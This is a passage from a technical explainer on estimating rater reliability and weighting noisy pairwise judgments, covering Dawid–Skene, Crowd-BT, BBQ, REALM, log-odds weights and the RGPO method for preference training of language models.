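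Real projects have many raters who share only some of their tasks. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) deals with this by placing each worker in several groups of three and applying the formula to each group. The developer measures the agreement rates on a limited number of comparisons, so the estimates contain sampling error.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The best-known method for this problem comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimated how often individual observers made errors in compiling patient records when the patient's true response was unavailable. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true responses and estimates each observer's error rates from it. It then uses those error rates to work out the most probable responses, and repeats the two steps.

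The steps below use the notation of *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018). $T_{qc}$ is the current probability that $c$ is the right answer to question $q$, and $\pi^{(a)}_{cl}$ is the probability that rater $a$ chooses $l$ when $c$ is right.

1. Set the first values of $T_{qc}$ by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if the current answers were right, counting a question that is 80% likely to have answer $c$ as 0.8 of a question:
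$$\pi^{(a)}_{cl} = \frac{\sum_q T_{qc}\,n^{(a)}_{ql}}{\sum_{l'}\sum_q T_{qc}\,n^{(a)}_{ql'}}, \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q T_{qc}.$$
Here $n^{(a)}_{ql}$ is the number of times rater $a$ chose $l$ for question $q$, usually 0 or 1, $Q$ is the number of questions, and $p_c$ is the share of questions with answer $c$.
3. Recalculate the answers from these error rates with Bayes' theorem:
$$T_{qc} = \frac{p_c\prod_a\prod_l \big(\pi^{(a)}_{cl}\big)^{n^{(a)}_{ql}}}{\sum_r p_r\prod_a\prod_l \big(\pi^{(a)}_{rl}\big)^{n^{(a)}_{ql}}}.$$
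4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The result is a table of error rates for each rater, called a confusion matrix, and a probability for each possible answer to each question. In a comparison, $c$ and $l$ are A or B. If a rater tends to pick whichever output comes first, the table will show a high error rate when the second is better and a low one when the first is better. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) describes a simpler version that gives each rater one accuracy for all questions.

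We can apply the simpler version to the three raters from the example. In 1,000 comparisons, we expect all three to agree on 390. We expect the first rater to disagree with both of the others on 150, the second on 190 and the third on 270.

| Estimated accuracy | First rater | Second rater | Third rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: match with the majority | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Round 2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
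| Round 3 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Final values | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The estimates in the first row are too high for the weaker raters because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Over the next rounds, the algorithm lowers them. Its estimate for the first rater also dips, then rises slowly toward 0.90. By the end, the algorithm no longer always follows the majority. On the 150 comparisons where the first rater disagrees with all the others, it gives that rater's choice a 72% chance of being right.

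Dawid and Skene called their procedure "slow but sure", and later work has mostly tried to speed it up. Sinha and colleagues replace the probabilities in step 3 with a definite answer for each question, which made the algorithm up to 7.84 times faster in their tests at similar accuracy. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) replaces the majority vote in step 1 with estimates based on how raters' answers correlate, much as in the three-rater formula. From that start, a single round reaches the best possible rate of error.

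The method is still in use. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to AI agents that examine microscope slides. Without any labels, it identified the agents' main errors, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to just two raters, both language models that classified code comments. Agreement between two raters isn't enough to determine their error rates, so the study also used 400 human labels.

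### Scores for outputs and raters together

Dawid–Skene treats every comparison as unrelated to the others, so it can't use a comparison that only one rater judged to estimate that rater's reliability. But comparisons are often related. If most raters prefer output A to B and B to C, a rater who prefers C to A has probably made a mistake, even if no other rater judged that pair.

*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) uses such connections by predicting the true preference partly from measurable features of the two items. In the model, each annotator has their own probability of reversing the true preference. Like Dawid–Skene, the algorithm alternates between estimating the true preferences and estimating these probabilities.

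Crowd-BT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, makes the connection through Bradley–Terry scores. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of two items, rater $k$ prefers A with probability

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_B - s_A),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the probability that the rater's choice follows the true preference. With $\eta_k = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With $\eta_k = \tfrac12$, the rater picks A half the time whatever the scores, and their judgments drop out of the calculation. With $\eta_k$ near 0, the rater is usually wrong, perhaps because they misread the instructions, and the model treats their choices as evidence for the opposite preference. To fit the model, a computer holds the $\eta$ values fixed while it improves the scores, then holds the scores fixed while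 it improves the $\eta$ values, and repeats.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents with known reading levels. They asked 624 people to say which of two passages was harder to read, and collected 12,728 judgments. Crowd-BT's best ranking put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before ranking did worse than the plain model. The raters were mostly good, so there was little to gain from estimating their reliability. Crowd-BT also estimated that about half of the raters were perfect, which is hard to believe given an average of 20 judgments each.

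Another approach is to estimate the rationality parameter $\beta_j$ separately for each rater. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, do this with a model from *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019). They start with all scores at 0 and all raters at 1, and adjust both in small steps to make the observed choices more probable. After each step they recentre the scores, and they can also fix the scale by making the raters' parameters average 1. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the output that a rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. A single judgment pushes $\beta_j$ in the direction of

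$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_j}\log\sigma(\beta_j\Delta) = \Delta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)\big).$$

A comparison pushes $\beta_j$ up when the rater chose the higher-scoring output and down when they didn't, and the downward push is largest when the two scores are far apart. The method therefore accounts for difficulty, so if two raters choose the higher-scoring output equally often, the one who judged closer pairs gets the higher $\beta_j$.

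Xie and colleagues prove that when raters differ in this way, estimating their parameters gives more precise scores in large samples than treating them all alike. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that judgments are independent.

The two models imply different kinds of mistake. When two outputs differ by 4 points, a rater with $\beta_j = 1$ picks the better one 98% of the time, while a Crowd-BT rater with $\eta_k = 0.9$ does so only 89% of the time. The first rater has trouble with close calls, and the second also gets some easy ones wrong, as a rater with occasional lapses in attention would. On the reading data, a version of Bradley–Terry with a separate noise level for each rater scored 68.6%, between the plain model and Crowd-BT. Lapses may therefore have described those raters slightly better than separate noise levels did, though the difference is small.

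Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, present a Bayesian version called BBQ. A rater of quality $q_r$ judges by the Bradley–Terry model with probability $q_r$ and otherwise flips a coin:

$$P_r(A \succ B) = q_r\,\sigma(s_A-s_B) + \frac{1-q_r}{2}.$$

Setting $q_r = 2\eta_k - 1$ turns BBQ's formula into Crowd-BT's. But $q_r$ can't be negative, so BBQ can only ignore a rater who is usually wrong, whereas Crowd-BT can reverse their choices. BBQ's advantage is that each round of its algorithm is guaranteed not to make the fit worse.

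In each round, the algorithm calculates the probability that each judgment was real and not a coin flip. If a rater's current quality is 0.8, a choice with a 90% probability under the scores counts as $0.72/(0.72+0.10) = 0.88$ of a real judgment, while a choice with a 10% probability counts as only 0.44. The rater's new quality is roughly the average of these values, adjusted toward a prior that matters most for raters with few judgments.

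Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on people's comparisons of 28 image compression models, resampling the raters to measure how often it picked the same winner as an official leaderboard. With raters who had passed eyesight and screen checks, BBQ picked that winner 99.9% of the time, and a Bayesian model that ignored rater quality did so 98.9% of the time. With unscreened raters, the rates were 61.4% and 23.6%. Crowd-BT's rate was 32.4%, but the version tested was a simplified implementation from Google Research. The methods were almost equally good at ordering all 28 models, so BBQ's benefit was mostly in finding the winner.

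Raters who agreed more with BBQ's final ranking also had higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.72 among the unscreened raters. The algorithm almost guarantees this correlation because it calculates quality from how well a rater's choices fit the scores behind the ranking, so the correlation doesn't show that raters with high quality scores were right.

### REALM and data with one label per item

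Many training datasets have only one label per item, because a second opinion on an old item costs as much as a first opinion on a new one. With no overlap there is no majority to vote with, and Dawid–Skene can't be used. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating the raters' expertise while training the language model that learns from their labels. If a question has $K$ possible labels, the probability that rater $i$ gives label $y$ to question $x$ is

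$$P(y \mid x, i) = e_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-e_i}{K},$$

where $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the language model's own prediction and $e_i$ is the rater's expertise, between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this number $\beta_i$, but it isn't the rationality parameter.) Each label is thus a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess. With two labels, the formula is the same as BBQ's, except that a language model supplies the probability in place of a table of scores.

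Training adjusts the language model and all the $e_i$ together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The model learns patterns that hold across many raters' labels. A rater's $e_i$ rises if their labels fit those patterns and falls if they don't, and a lower $e_i$ gives the rater's labels less effect on the model. The model's prediction takes the place of a second rater, so the only extra information the method needs is who gave each label.

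Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four sets of real labels from crowd workers and trained raters. From each set they kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the known right answers, such as the top and bottom 150 of the 4,048 workers who had marked personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small language model from Google. The table shows the percentage of test items that the 250-million-parameter version classified correctly. "Plain" means ordinary training that ignores who gave each label.

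| | Personal attacks | Toxicity | Film reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| One label per item: plain | 84.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 | 62.1 |
| One label per item: REALM | 92.4 | 67.8 | 87.0 | 62.5 |
| All labels: plain | 84.6 | 70.8 | 88.2 | 61.3 |
| All labels: majority vote | 84.9 | 66.6 | 86.7 | 61.6 |
| All labels: Dawid–Skene | 91.6 | 69.9 | 88.6 | 60.6 |
| All labels: REALM | 93.5 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 61.5 |
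| Training on right answers | 96.3 | 74.4 | 90.8 | 70.2 |

REALM was the best method on the first three datasets with either kind of data, and also with a larger version of the model. It beat the next best method by 2.9 points on average, and by more when each item had one label. When items had several labels, Dawid–Skene achieved most of REALM's improvement on personal attacks but did slightly worse than plain training on toxicity.

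The last dataset, GoEmotions, was a control. Its 82 raters were trained and similar in quality, and REALM always scored within 0.4 points of the best alternative. Using REALM on uniformly good raters would therefore neither help nor hurt much. The results on the other three datasets probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary workforce, because the test pools left out raters of middling reliability.

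Ghiasvand and colleagues also checked the accuracy of their expertise estimates by simulating raters on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each pool had three raters, with one label per question. The order of the estimates always matched the raters' true order. On the four datasets with three to five options, a rater who was right 90% of the time received an expertise estimate between 0.81 and 0.99. On PIQA, which has two-option questions about everyday physics, such a rater received 0.28 when the other two raters were bad and 0.44 when one of them was also good.

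Part of the gap comes from how expertise is defined. A rater with expertise $e$ also guesses right some of the time, so if the model's prediction is correct, their accuracy is $e + (1-e)/K$. With two options, an accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to an expertise of 0.8, and the estimate of 0.28 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.64, which is still a large error.

With two options, a rater's guessing is hard to distinguish from a model's uncertainty about the right answer. Suppose raters choose A on 75% of questions of a certain kind. The right answer might always be A, with raters guessing half the time, or raters might never guess and A might be right for only 75% of those questions. Both explanations predict the same labels. With four options, they are easier to distinguish, because guesses would spread over all the wrong options, while uncertainty between A and B would leave C and D unused.

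Every comparison of two AI outputs is a two-option question. Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't test REALM on comparisons, but the same problem arises with a reward model: careful raters who judge outputs of similar quality are hard to distinguish from careless raters who judge outputs of unequal quality. From one judgment per comparison, a developer can probably rank the raters but not measure how good each one is. The ranking alone may be enough to improve training, since two of the three datasets on which REALM helped had only two labels. Decisions that depend on how good a rater is, such as how many votes a judgment should count for, need more evidence. Having several raters judge the same comparisons can provide it, because the three-rater formula recovers all the accuracies from two-option data. Gold items, which are tasks whose right answers the developer already knows, can also provide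 it.

### Hard items, specialists and bad majorities

The formula for three raters and the simple version of Dawid–Skene both assume that raters err independently, but real raters tend to make mistakes on the same items. Joglekar and colleagues examined workers comparing photographs, workers answering questions about images, and students grading one another's assignments. In each dataset, raters all agreed on some tasks and split almost evenly on others, so errors clustered on the hard tasks.

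Raters look more accurate than they are when their mistakes cluster on the same hard items. Suppose three raters are each right 95% of the time on easy comparisons and 55% of the time on hard ones. If half the comparisons are hard, their true accuracy is 75%. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of the easy comparisons and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall, and the three-rater formula converts this to an accuracy of 82%. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses the problem by giving each item its own parameters, including one for difficulty. Bradley–Terry models already account for some of the variation in difficulty, because in them mistakes are more likely when two scores are close. Joglekar and colleagues found that the error ranges they calculated for workers were usually about right on real data, even without such corrections.

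All the basic methods also give each rater a fixed reliability. For a chemist who judges both chemistry and law, that estimate averages the two subjects and may describe neither. CQA researchers had the same problem and scored people separately by subject. One version of REALM does this too, with a separate expertise value for each rater on each dataset. In one simulation, three raters were each right 90% of the time on one set of questions and 10% of the time on the other two. The largest model answered 61.4% of test questions correctly with REALM and 54.9% with plain training, compared with 64.8% when trained on the right answers. But splitting a rater's history by subject leaves fewer judgments for each estimate.

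The assumption that most raters do better than chance is harder to relax, because a crowd that is usually wrong produces the same agreement as one that is usually right. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters of varying reliability judging 400 pairs, with ten judgments per pair. The table shows the percentage of all pairs that each method then ranked correctly.

| Average reliability of raters | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting with every $\eta_k = 1$ | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold items |
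|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| 0.67 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.50 | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 0.33 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

When most raters were usually wrong, Crowd-BT without gold items treated the majority as reliable and produced a ranking close to the reverse of the true one. Starting it with each rater's results on five gold items was enough to prevent this. Five items give only a very rough estimate of one rater's reliability, but the combined results from 100 raters show clearly whether most of them are usually right or wrong.

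Dawid–Skene fails in the same way. Ghiasvand and colleagues ran it on simulated pools with one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, a model trained on Dawid–Skene's answers scored 19.4%, worse than guessing. With REALM, the score was 56.6%. The two bad raters did far worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two, although the paper describes them as "near-random".

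REALM's formula doesn't rule out a model that learns the wrong answers and assigns high expertise to the two bad raters. It most likely succeeded here because Flan-T5 had already learned a good deal about such questions before this training, so its first predictions tended to match the good rater's labels. The results on PIQA are consistent with this. When the expertise values adjusted slowly, the model learned the bad labels first and ended at about 41% accuracy, below chance. When they adjusted quickly, it reached 66%. A reward model could benefit from the same head start on subjects its underlying language model has already learned well, but it would have less prior knowledge of hard or unfamiliar material.

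### A shared taste for longer outputs

Raters who share a bias can mislead these methods even if they are right most of the time. Suppose two raters like long outputs. They choose correctly 90% of the time when the better output is longer, but only 40% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, each is 65% accurate overall. A third rater ignores length and is right 75% of the time in both cases.

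The two biased raters agree with each other on 82% of comparisons in the first case and 52% in the second, or 67% overall. Each agrees with the third rater 57.5% of the time. The three-rater formula then gives

$$p_{\text{biased}} = \tfrac12+\sqrt{\frac{0.17\times0.075}{2\times0.075}} \approx 0.79, \qquad p_{\text{unbiased}} = \tfrac12+\sqrt{\frac{0.075\times0.075}{2\times0.17}} \approx 0.63.$$

The best of the three raters now looks like the worst. More judgments won't correct this, because the agreement rates are already exact, but replacing one of the biased raters with a second unbiased one would. The formula then correctly gives 75% for both unbiased raters and 65% for the remaining biased one. A bias that only one rater has looks like ordinary error, but when two raters share it, the formula counts the agreement it causes as accuracy.

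Estimating reliability while training a reward model doesn't remove the problem. If most raters favour length, the reward model learns to give long outputs high scores. Those raters' judgments then match the scores well, so they receive a high $\beta_j$. Raters who don't favour length look noisy and their judgments count for less, which makes the model favour length even more.

AI judges may be especially prone to this. In Gehrmann's experiment, the two AI judges agreed with each other 89% of the time, and each agreed with people about 72% of the time. From these rates, the three-rater formula would estimate reliability at 94% for each AI judge and 75% for the human rater. If the two models mostly share habits, as Gehrmann suspects, the 94% largely reflects those habits rather than reliability.

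A developer who suspects a particular bias can look for it by relabeling the choices. In the example, the labels A and B hide the bias. If the developer instead labels each choice "the longer output" or "the shorter output" and runs the full Dawid–Skene algorithm, each rater gets two error rates, one for comparisons in which the longer output is better and one for those in which the shorter is. With enough data, the biased raters' 10% and 60% would stand out against the third rater's 25% and 25%. This works because the raters' errors in the example are independent once the algorithm takes length into account. Relabeling can't reveal a bias tied to a feature that nobody thought to record, but gold items can, provided that the people who set the right answers don't share the bias.

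## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

After estimating each rater's reliability, a developer has to decide how much each judgment should count. Probability theory gives the best weights for raters who err independently and whose accuracy is known. The advantage over counting every vote equally shrinks when accuracy has to be estimated. Weighting can also do harm when raters disagree because they want different things.

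### The log-odds rule

Suppose several raters judge the same comparison, and before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be the better output. Rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. By Bayes' theorem, this rater's vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a vote for B divides the odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote has a weight of

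$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and the developer should pick the output whose supporters have the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*.

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 90% rater therefore outvotes five 60% raters, whose combined weight is 2.03, but not six, whose combined weight is 2.43. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

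On a panel with one rater at 0.9 and five at 0.6, the rule always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time. Weighting all votes equally, with a coin flip for ties, would be right only 77% of the time. But weights don't always change the outcome. With raters at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the two weaker raters have a combined weight of 2.23, just above the best rater's 2.20, so the weighted vote always matches the simple majority.

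The Dawid–Skene algorithm already applies these weights when it recalculates the answers. When a rater at 0.9 disagrees with raters at 0.7 and 0.6, the weights favour the lone rater by 0.94, the log-odds of the 72% probability in the earlier example. The rationality parameter $\beta_j$ works the same way. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater picks the higher-scoring output are $\beta_j$ times the score gap, so on any one comparison the best weights are proportional to the raters' $\beta_j$. As Liu and colleagues note, each rater has the same $\beta_j$ in every context, so the weight can't vary by subject.

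The accuracy of the weighted vote depends on a quantity that Berend and Kontorovich call the committee potential:

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i-\tfrac12\right) w_i.$$

"Consistency of Weighted Majority Votes" analyzes independent raters who choose between two answers, with each vote weighted by $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that rater $i$ is right. It proves that the chance of a wrong decision is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, and that this chance can be small only if $\Phi$ is large. A rater who is right 90% of the time adds 0.88 to $\Phi$, and one who is right 60% of the time adds 0.04, so it takes about 22 of the weaker raters to add as much as one of the stronger. Six of the weaker raters can outvote a stronger one only when all six give the same answer, which happens about 5% of the time.

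### Weights from estimated accuracies

Berend and Kontorovich then suppose that the developer doesn't know the raters' accuracies but has tested each rater $i$ on $m_i$ questions, of which the rater got $k_i$ right. In this case, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies.

One option is to put $k_i/m_i$ into the log-odds formula. With this plug-in weight, the error bound approaches the one for known accuracies as the number of test questions grows, but a newcomer who gets three out of three right receives an infinite weight and overrules everybody else. A more cautious weight, $k_i/m_i - \tfrac12$, can't exceed one half. It has a guarantee even if each rater has answered only one test question, but the guarantee requires many raters, because the cautious weight gives a single excellent rater less influence than their accuracy warrants.

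A best rule does exist if the developer can say in advance how accuracies vary among raters. If they follow a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, a standard choice for unknown probabilities, the optimal weight is

$$\ln\frac{a+k_i}{b+m_i-k_i}.$$

With $a=b=1$, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand.

| Test result | Plug-in weight | Cautious weight | Optimal weight for $a=b=1$ |
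|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right of 3 | infinite | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 6 right of 10 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 9 right of 10 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 90 right of 100 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 2.11 |

Only the last column gives a rater more weight for 90 out of 100 than for nine out of ten.

Berend and Kontorovich compared the weights in simulations with five raters. When they drew the raters' accuracies evenly from 0 to 1, the optimal weights did best throughout, and the plug-in weights needed about 60 test questions per rater to overtake the cautious ones. When they instead chose the accuracies that put the cautious weights at the greatest disadvantage, the plug-in weights overtook them after about 13 questions. Even in such cases, the cautious weights seem to add little error. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that they never add more than one sixteenth, or about six percentage points, to the error rate when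 the developer knows the accuracies.

They also offer a check that uses only the test results. The developer calculates $\delta = \sum_i 1/\sqrt{m_i}$ and trusts the panel only if its estimated potential is high enough. The chance that a panel passes this check and then decides wrongly is at most $\delta$. For five raters with 100 test questions each, $\delta$ is 0.5, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.05 would take 10,000 questions per rater.

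These results assume independent errors and tests with known answers. If accuracies are instead estimated from agreement between raters, the two raters in the earlier example who both favor long outputs would each get about two and a half times the weight of the third, even though the third is the best of the three.

### Weighted votes against equal votes

A 2017 benchmark compared 17 methods on five sets of crowd workers' answers. Four sets consisted of multiple-choice tasks, on which it tested nine or thirteen methods that estimate workers' quality, depending on the set. The table shows the percentage of tasks that equal-weight voting and Dawid–Skene got right, and how many of the quality-based methods beat equal-weight voting.

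| Task | Answers per task | Equal votes | Dawid–Skene | Methods that beat equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two products the same? | 3 | 89.66 | 93.66 | 8 of 13 |
| Is this tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.31 | 96.00 | 13 of 13 |
| How relevant is this document? | 4.9 | 54.19 | 61.30 | 6 of 9 |
| What age rating should this website have? | 8.4 | 36.04 | 36.05 | 7 of 9 |

Estimating quality helped in 34 of 44 cases, but results depended heavily on the method. On the product task, one method scored 64.64%, 25 points lower than counting votes equally. On the fifth dataset, where workers scored the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, the plain average beat all three weighted methods.

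Dawid–Skene did well on the product task, probably because it estimates each worker's error rates separately for matching and different products. Workers need to spot only one difference to know that two products differ, but they have to check every feature to know that they are the same. They were therefore much better at recognising different products than matching ones, which a single accuracy per worker can't represent. Dawid–Skene scored 71.59 on a measure that balances missed matches against false ones, compared with 59.05 for equal votes.

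Later comparisons are less favourable to weighting. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) found no statistically significant difference between weighted and equal votes on simple labelling tasks, except one where workers probably varied more in ability. It concludes that weighting helps when workers differ widely in accuracy and each has answered enough questions to show it. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) examined datasets with many answers per question and found that most methods did worse than a simple majority, and only its own did significantly better. On the tweets, however, every method beat equal votes despite 20 answers per task.

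Many dataset builders give every annotator's vote equal weight. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found majority voting in 34% of the labelled datasets it reviewed and Dawid–Skene in only two publications, although 46% of the datasets did not come with a clear explanation of how their makers settled disagreements. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combined labels from eleven language models by equal vote, citing earlier studies in which equal voting beat Dawid–Skene when 10 to 20 good annotators judged each item.

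These findings suggest that weighting human feedback is most useful when each comparison has only a few judgments and the raters differ greatly in skill. But the benchmarks measure how often a method recovers the right label, while developers care about how the trained chatbot behaves.

### How RGPO uses reliability in training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without using a reward model. DPO ordinarily gives a pair decided by three votes to two the same weight in training as a unanimous one.

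RGPO first runs Dawid–Skene on all the votes, with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. For each label, this estimates the probability that a rater chooses it when it is correct. The rater's reliability score, $q_j$, is the average of these three probabilities. A rater who ignores the outputs scores one third. RGPO discards comparisons whose most probable label is a tie, because DPO needs a winner and a loser.

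The next step measures how strongly the raters agree on each remaining comparison. Leaving out anyone who voted for a tie, let $P_i$ be the share of the total reliability score that belongs to raters who chose A. The training weight of comparison $i$ is

$$\tilde s_i = \tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\frac{1-H_i}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad H_i = -P_i\log_2 P_i-(1-P_i)\log_2(1-P_i).$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the two sides have equal reliability. The constant $\lambda$, normally 1, controls how much the weights differ. RGPO then multiplies each comparison's term in the DPO loss by its weight:

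$$\mathcal L = -\sum_i \tilde s_i \log\sigma\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot in training produces an output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability for its earlier version, and $\tau$ sets how close the two must stay. Training raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones, and comparisons with larger weights have more influence.

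With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote 0.59 and an even split 0.50. An even split therefore still counts 57% as much as a unanimous vote. Reliability also has less effect here than under the log-odds rule. A rater with a score of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as one with 0.6, whereas log-odds weights for those accuracies would differ by a factor of 5.4. If all four raters agree, the comparison has the same weight however reliable they are.

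Huang and colleagues used two datasets of human votes on which output was more helpful. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, with four votes each, from 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons, with up to six votes each. They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. For each method, they compared training on equally weighted votes with training on RGPO's labels and weights.

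Two automated benchmarks then compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday instructions and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult ones. The table gives win rates in percent, first with equal votes and then with RGPO. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for long answers.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
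|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
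| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Across 36 results, including the uncorrected AlpacaEval scores, RGPO raised 32 and lowered four. The four declines were all for Qwen. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The average gain was 8.3 points with SimPO, 1.4 with DPO and 0.9 with IPO.

Some of RGPO's largest gains were partial recoveries from harmful training. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%. DPO on HelpSteer2 also left Llama slightly worse than no training, and RGPO roughly cancelled the loss. The evidence of a benefit is clearer on MultiPref, where training on equal votes already improved most scores and RGPO usually improved them further.

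### What drives RGPO's gain

Huang and colleagues removed each part of RGPO in turn, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on equal votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Training weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

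The Dawid–Skene labels produced 50–70% of the full gain, and adding the training weights produced the rest. The weights produced no gain when used without the labels.

However, differences of a point or two may be chance. When Huang and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the length-corrected score was 36.4 at $\lambda = 2.5$ and 39.1 at $\lambda = 3$, although the weights hardly change between those settings. That difference is as large as RGPO's gain over plain DPO on the same measure, and the listed settings include only one random seed. With the stronger weighting of $1-H_i$ itself, a three-to-one vote counts only a fifth as much as a unanimous one, and the scores fell back to the level of plain DPO.

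Compared with equal votes, the Dawid–Skene labels can change which output wins, and they turn many more comparisons into ties. On MultiPref, ties rose from 12% of comparisons to 29%, and on HelpSteer2 from 12% to 32%. RGPO discards ties, so it trained on 19% fewer MultiPref comparisons than plain DPO, and each pass through the data took 19% less time. The smaller dataset accounts for the time saved, though Huang and colleagues credit it to less noisy data and the adaptive weights.

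So the gain may come from dropping unclear comparisons and have little to do with knowing which raters are reliable. Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as a strength, because weighting votes equally forces a decision on ambiguous comparisons. To show that RGPO does more than remove doubtful data, they trained DPO on equally weighted votes after deleting those that raters had marked "not-confident" or "random-guess". The resulting model scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction and 45.2% on Arena-Hard, better than plain DPO but worse than RGPO. They add that raters' reports of their own confidence can be noisy or incomplete.

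This test removed much less data than RGPO did. It deleted 1,712 of 41,844 votes (4%), while RGPO dropped 1,753 more comparisons than equal votes did (17% of the dataset). The deletion still produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A closer test would discard as many comparisons as RGPO did, choosing those with the narrowest margins under equal votes.

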